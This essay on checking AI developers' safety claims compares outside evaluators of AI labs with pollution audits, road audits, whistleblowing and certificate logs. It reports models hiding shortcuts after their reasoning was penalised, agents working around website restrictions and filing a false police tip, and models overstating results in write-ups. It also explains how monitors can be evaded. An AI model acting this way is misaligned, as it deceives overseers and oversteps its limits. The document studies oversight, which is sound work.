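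An earlier review had more independent evidence. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on a different risk, that its models could contribute to a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic rated this risk very low, partly because of a survey of its own staff. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. This part of its judgment therefore did not depend on Anthropic's word.

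In both cases METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. Anyone who hears only that an outside evaluator agreed with Anthropic will not know about those objections.

### The acceleration assessment

In November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears directly on how soon an argument from limited capability will stop holding. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company and worked roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR still lacked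 unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, a combined index of test scores, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this guess was uncertain.

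Readers can examine and dispute the index, but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, but the redactions also suit the company's commercial interests, and readers can't tell how much each counted. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

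METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows that certain evidence exists, but not that it supports the conclusion. Redaction on this scale is avoidable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked.

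| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR worked from | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, and interviews with staff |
| What Anthropic removed from METR's text | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What a reader must take on trust | That the internal report was accurate and complete, and that METR judged the unpublished examples fairly | That Anthropic showed METR a fair selection, and that METR interpreted the hidden evidence well |

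METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

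METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than anything it had observed in current ones.

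According to the summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The line omits two of METR's qualifications, the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range.

### How independent the evaluator is

Outside reviews of this kind are recent. Anthropic released its first report on misalignment risk, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with an internal review and one by METR. METR said at the time that its own practices would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

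Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, and the two are too close. On the last point, he quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

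METR's later reviews showed independent judgment. It called one of Anthropic's arguments far from adequate and said publicly that the company might have crossed a threshold it had not declared, which is more than EY did for years at Wirecard. But independent judgment doesn't give a reviewer the power to obtain evidence. Two and a half people can't read much of a company's output when a single search covers 481 million transcripts, so they have to rely on the company's staff and software to find what matters.

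Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that AI has automated some components of the company's AI research but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end. The contrast with Anthropic's conclusion may reflect a real difference between the companies or a different way of measuring, and readers can't tell which from the two conclusions alone.

### When a penalty teaches silence

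Many monitors depend on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that this involves two links. The text must reflect the computation that produced the model's answer, and the monitor must be able to judge the text. Evidence for one link does not establish the other. In one of their tests, a monitor correctly identified which answers a model had changed after a hint from a supposed authority. But a rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the monitor's success did not show that reading the reasoning had helped.

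*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how training can damage the first of these links. Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, while doing the work properly earns 0.6 on average because it sometimes fails. The developer then subtracts 0.5 either whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut or whenever a separate test detects one.

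| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning a shortcut | Penalty for every shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works properly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without a penalty, a model gains nothing by staying silent about a shortcut. Penalizing the mention makes silent shortcuts earn the most reward, so training makes them more common, even if the model has no intention of hiding anything. Proper work earns the most only if the penalty applies to the shortcut itself, and in this example a separate test would have to catch more than 80 percent of the silent shortcuts.

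A monitor that counted how often Google's model mentioned shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement. Finding the shortcuts it did not mention required evidence other than the model's own account. Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training the model tried to game its grading.

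Anthropic, like Google, has put pressure on this link. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic admitted in its August report to exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure, and he says it did so quite a lot. Its monitors may therefore see less than they once did, and a clean transcript is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Unintended actions and overstated results

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. It sorts them into four groups, which include submitting a sensitive form and reaching data that required a fee or an access token. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and suspended live internet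 access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but they mean readers must rely on Anthropic's own account of how serious most of the cases were.

There is a second account of one case. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and did little harm, which supports Anthropic's view of the impact, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Both views can be right, since Anthropic's monitoring let the tip through and took weeks to detect it. A fault that recurred weekly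 would have happened eight or nine times in those two months.

Agents' reports on their own work can also mislead. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, they achieved 15 percent and 2 percent of its gain, respectively, but their write-ups overstated the results.

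Epoch AI could check the model's work because it had the human method to compare with and measured the gains itself. A research manager often has no such comparison and no time to measure, and may ask another model to review the write-up. That review may be unreliable. In a laboratory test by Li and colleagues, a jury of models labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, even though it had the reference answers.

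### Staff who talk to evaluators

An evaluator who relies on a company's documents needs employees who will say what the documents leave out, so a dispute at OpenAI matters beyond the people involved. On 9 October 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

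The three fired researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

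Parts of both accounts could be true. Evaluators handle material that would help competitors or attackers, so a company needs rules about what staff may pass on and how. But enforcing such a rule can make other employees cautious, whatever the company's reason for enforcing it, because they will act on what they believe happened. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing had worried about what would happen if they reported being pressured, and that kind of worry can keep people quiet without any further dismissals. METR held only about fifteen interviews at Anthropic, so a few guarded answers in a similar exercise elsewhere could change what an evaluator learns.

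### What a developer's disclosures can establish

Developers choose most of what they disclose, so some of their claims are more credible than others. An admission of failure is fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent one. In Tirole's model, the reports to doubt are those that suit everyone below the principal, and a statement that monitors found nothing serious suits the agents' developer. Admissions can also be selective, since a company may publish a small failure because the people it affected would have made it public anyway.

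Disclosures are a poor guide to how often failures happen. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents and detects 10 percent of them, while another has 20 and detects 80 percent. If both publish everything they find, the first reports 10 incidents and the second 16, so the safer and more watchful company looks worse. A regulator who punished companies based on how many failures they disclosed would give them a reason to stay silent, just as the misplaced penalty did for Google's model.

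The same company may also describe an event differently to different audiences. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged its models' behaviour in the security incidents to be misaligned. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were due to a faulty test setup rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from that explanation. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better, but defended its overall record by pointing to safety measures that had cost it money. Those costs are some evidence of good faith, but they don't help a legislator decide whether a particular letter is accurate.

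Outsiders can best check a disclosure when the event left evidence outside the developer's control. The Philadelphia police had their own record of the tip and could dispute Anthropic's handling of it. No outside organisation holds copies of training runs, internal transcripts or a monitor's missed alerts, so only the company's staff, or an evaluator with access to the originals, could contradict the company's account of them.

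## Checks that reach past the intermediaries

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has had a similar problem with its factories. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. In 2009 and 2010, the Board let a team of economists change this arrangement for about half of the plants in two regions and compare the results.

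### The Gujarat experiment

Under the existing rules, the Board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimated in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

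The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that firm.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings it would include.
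4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some plants that had kept the old arrangement. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of those plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but only 41 percent did in the back-checks. Suspiciously, 73 percent of the auditors' particle readings lay between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

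Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some remained, since 39 percent of particle readings still lay just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of back-checks. The improvement was not due to better auditors, because many firms worked under both arrangements, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant had not hired it.

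About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at plants under the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because accurate reports changed what plants did mainly where the Board was likely to act on them. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70 percent of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time.

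More frequent inspections had less effect. In a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same researchers describe a trial that raised the number of government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that too many steps separated an inspection from a penalty.

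The changes to the audits were tested as a package, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of each one. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could take higher pay without doing more work if nobody checked them, and back-checks would achieve little if a reputation for leniency still won business. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

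They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, that the benefit of lower pollution was $7,300. Two years may be too short to judge the reform, since the colleges could eventually start colluding with the auditors. The colleges also used the same measuring methods as the auditors, so no back-check could reveal a fault in those methods.

### Road audits in Indonesia

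Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested a simpler change in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a government-funded road. Government auditors normally visited about 4 percent of such projects. Before construction began, Olken told a random selection of villages that an audit was certain.

To estimate how much money went missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, surveyed suppliers' prices and asked villagers what workers had earned. They compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. On average, 24 percent of the spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points.

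Almost 20 percent was still missing in the audited villages. The auditors mostly found procedural faults and rarely found proof of theft, so even officials who were sure to be audited faced only a modest risk of exposure. Officials in those villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, perhaps replacing one kind of corruption with another.

Olken also tried to involve the villagers, who would benefit from a better road. Invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but had little effect on total missing spending. They reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up most of the cost. A villager has a strong reason to make sure he is paid, but may leave checking the gravel to others. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, which kept village officials from steering the forms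 to their supporters.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined this experiment and found that the villagers' involvement substantially reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but that the effect disappeared where there was one. A second check may therefore add little if people stop looking because they expect someone else to check.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

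People other than official auditors can also get round an intermediary. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case and did not always credit the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, for example, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than the executive Sherron Watkins.

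| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |

Employees learn about fraud through their ordinary work, whereas an outside investigator must search for it. But employees often suffer for speaking up. Of those who gave their names, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly. Auditors who exposed a fraud were also more likely to lose the client than those who did not.

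Financial rewards seem to encourage people to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. The successful claimants in the study collected $46.7 million on average. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for other differences between industries, though this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. They found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect.

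The study could include only frauds that somebody exposed. If auditors stop many frauds before they become public, these figures understate the auditors' value. The companies also settled the cases without a verdict, so some may have involved negligence or mistakes instead of fraud.

### How many checks are enough

A principal who can check some items directly has to decide how many. If a share f of the items is false and she checks n of them at random, then:

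P(finding at least one false item) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a pipe crew invents one reading in a hundred, repeating 299 readings gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one invented reading. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance is three divided by the share of false items.

| Share of items that are false | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
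|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The total number of items hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample. The same 299 checks work for a hundred thousand readings or a hundred million, so sampling is attractive when AI systems produce more work than people can read. Sampling is good at finding recurring faults, but it is likely to miss a single one, such as one false step in a long argument or one malicious line in a program.

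The formula also assumes that the intermediary has no say in which items the principal checks, and that every check of a false item exposes it. If checks expose only half of the false items they cover, she needs about twice as many checks. A run of 299 clean results is good evidence that fewer than about 1 percent of the readings are false, but it does not show that every reading is genuine.

Checks can also prevent false reports. Let g be what a link gains from a false report, p the chance of a check, d the chance that a check exposes the falsehood, and L everything the link loses if that happens, including the original gain. A link that cares only about the money does better to be honest when:

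p × d × L > g

If a false report is worth $1,000 and every check exposes it, checking 20 percent of reports deters a link that would lose more than $5,000 if caught. At Indonesia's usual audit rate of 4 percent, the loss has to exceed $25,000. A poorly paid official may not have that much to lose, and the principal then has to check more often. Olken's experiment raised the chance of a check, p, almost to 1, but the chance that a check exposed a false report, d, stayed low because the auditors seldom found proof of theft.

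People have to know about the checks and believe that a penalty will follow, but they must not be able to predict which items the principal will check. Large penalties also have a drawback, because Tirole's model of collusion implies that the more a guilty party stands to lose, the more it will pay the checker to keep quiet.

When a developer trains an AI model, reward takes the place of money, as in the earlier example of a penalty for shortcuts. The checks can affect the model's behaviour even if it has no information about them, because training adjusts it according to its scores. But if the model can detect when it is being checked, it may learn to behave well only then.

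### What a signature proves

A principal who cannot visit the source may still be able to learn where a report came from. The web has a provenance record that works on a very large scale. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks for a certificate. This is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that the site controls that address. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, most of which can issue one for any site. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created false certificates for Google's sites, and someone used one to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

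Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that let anyone add a certificate and prevent anyone from removing one without being detected. Each log links its entries with hashes, so altering an old entry would conflict with summaries that other people have already saved. The main browsers now reject certificates that lack signed receipts from such logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates issued for their sites without permission, which is how Google learned in 2015 that Symantec had issued one for google.com.

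The logs do not prevent a bad certificate from being issued, and they help only if somebody checks them. From February 2024, a Croatian authority issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address used by the company Cloudflare. Public logs recorded them, but Cloudflare did not notice until September 2025. A genuine certificate also does not show that a site is honest, because a swindler can get one for a misspelt version of a bank's name.

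Similar records for AI agents are at an early stage. Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility pass up the chain along with the signed attestations. If A suffers a loss because of C's work, A holds B liable, and B seeks compensation from C. For long chains, they suggest points where an agent must either accept liability for everything below it or stop and ask a person for new authority. Liability gives B a reason to check C's work if B has something to lose and someone eventually discovers the error.

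*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) introduces a record for tasks that pass between companies. The software that runs an agent signs a hash of each output, and the agent never holds the key. Each hand-off also needs signatures from both the company delegating the task and the company receiving it. A thief who steals the receiving company's key still cannot forge a delegation from the other company. In simpler designs, where only the receiving company signs, the verifier accepts the forgery.

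In a test with 30 tasks, this record added about 5 percent to the total time. It requires the first company's system to be online at every hand-off, and it fails if someone steals both keys or the two companies collude. It also assumes that the software signs what the agent really produced. If an attacker tricks an agent into writing something harmful, the record will correctly show which company's system released it.

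Few organisations are ready for such records. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found no production-ready standard for tracing authority through several hand-offs. It cites a survey in which only 21.9 percent of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6 percent used shared keys for them. A signature made with a shared key cannot show which agent acted. The paper adds that provenance can establish where an agent came from, but not why it acts as it does.

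A signature shows who made a statement, but not whether it is true. A provenance record can still repair some failures. One would have let Defense HUMINT trace every assessment that used the discredited defector's report. A board with the crew's signed original can read the doubts that later summaries left out. Proof-carrying data goes further by showing that each link followed an agreed calculation.

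### When the principal cannot judge the work

An engineer who reaches a chimney in Gujarat can take an air sample in about 45 minutes and learn whether the auditor's figure was right. But even full access to an AI model's research may not be enough to tell whether it is sound. A few checks are still useful then, because they don't require the principal to judge the model's ordinary output.

Planted cases are one example. Rahman's restaurant owner could test her employee because she knew when she had taken money from the till. Known answers can also test the checker. Olken built several test roads, where he knew nothing had been stolen, to learn how much material normally disappears during construction. Without them, his engineers would have counted ordinary waste as missing money.

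Bodkin and colleagues describe a version for AI developers called oversight red-teaming, which Chan and colleagues proposed. The developer directs an AI system to sabotage research and sees whether its normal monitoring catches the attempt. The result applies only to the kinds of sabotage someone thought to try. The test also takes expert time, and staff have to make sure no planted fault ends up in a real product.

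A test that a computer can run takes less work to repeat than a check done by a person. Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if its result can be verified precisely. If a task is too subjective or complex for that, the system keeps dividing it until each part has a suitable test or formal proof. This lets people confirm results they could not have produced themselves. But some work can't be divided this way. A model trained against the tests may also learn to exploit their gaps, so some tests should be kept hidden from it.

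If work can't be tested today, later events may show whether it was sound. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent should put down a deposit, which it can lose if the client successfully challenges the work within a fixed period. An error found after that period would still damage the agent's reputation. Chan and colleagues propose that developers trace defects back to the human and automated reviews that missed them, and record how long each defect took to surface. These records could help identify which reviewers deserve trust, but only after the damage is done, so they are a poor safeguard against irreversible failures.

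### Comprehension audits

The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 test the people responsible for the work. An auditor with expert knowledge chooses a piece of AI research, studies it, and gives the staff who accepted it short notice of a meeting. In perhaps 90 minutes, the staff explain the work's design, how they produced it, its results and how it might fail. They may use AI to find and display documents but not to answer questions. For every important aspect, at least one of them has to show adequate understanding.

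The team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes specific gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company may not release or use any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. If failures recur, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything. Individuals face no punishment, which is meant to reduce the temptation to bluff.

Bodkin and colleagues use the sampling formula to set the number of audits. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one case. If the share is 5 percent, the same chance requires 90 audits, which may be more than a company will tolerate. Auditors would therefore also look for warning signs, such as a fall in human review. In a sample of open-source AI projects, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026. This drop suggests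 people are paying less attention, although longer changes may need fewer comments per line.

These audits address a lack of time or incentive, because staff who might have to explain their work have a reason to read it. They can also reveal a lack of competence, but they can't fix it. If AI research became too difficult for anyone to explain, teams would fail the audits and development would stop. A company racing its competitors would then be under pressure to lower the standard.

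A team that understands its work can still be wrong about it, and its auditor may share the mistaken belief, just as NASA's managers and engineers may have shared a standard that made seal damage look normal. The audits don't require staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, because researchers don't know enough to answer. A team could therefore pass without knowing whether its model pursues aims that nobody intended. No company has yet tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot that has no power to stop development.

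### Matching checks to failures

| Check | Failure it can repair | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random back-checks | Access, incentive | Independent staff and site visits | Miss rare faults and errors in shared methods |
| Assigning and paying auditors centrally | Incentive | A central fund and control over who audits whom | Auditor and client can still make private deals |
| Asking the source directly, as EY eventually asked the banks | Access | Little, if the source will answer | Needs a source the intermediary does not control |
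| Rewarding insiders who report fraud | Access, incentive | Large payments | Insiders may not know, or may fear for their jobs |
| Provenance records | Access to original reports | Shared standards and secure keys | A signed report can be false |
| Planted cases | Incentive | Designing realistic faults | Cover only faults that someone can devise |
| Tests a computer can run | Competence, time | Writing the tests and keeping some hidden | Leave gaps that training can exploit |
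| Delayed outcomes | Competence | Waiting, and the harm done meanwhile | Too late if the harm is permanent |
| Comprehension audits | Incentive, time | Expert auditors with inside access | Understanding does not guarantee correctness |

The board with the ageing pipes could combine several of these checks fairly cheaply. It could choose pipes at random from the plant's full plan, including the bends, and pay a metallurgist directly to measure them with a gauge from a different supplier than the crew's. That would address access, competence and incentive, and guard against the metallurgist and the crew making the same error.

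The person who has to approve an AI model's program has fewer options. She can run hidden tests, plant faults to see whether the trusted model reports them, and ask the developer's staff to explain parts she picks at random. These checks would probably expose a careless reviewer or a common kind of mistake. They could all miss a single fault that no test triggers, nobody thought to plant, and no person would recognise when reading the code.
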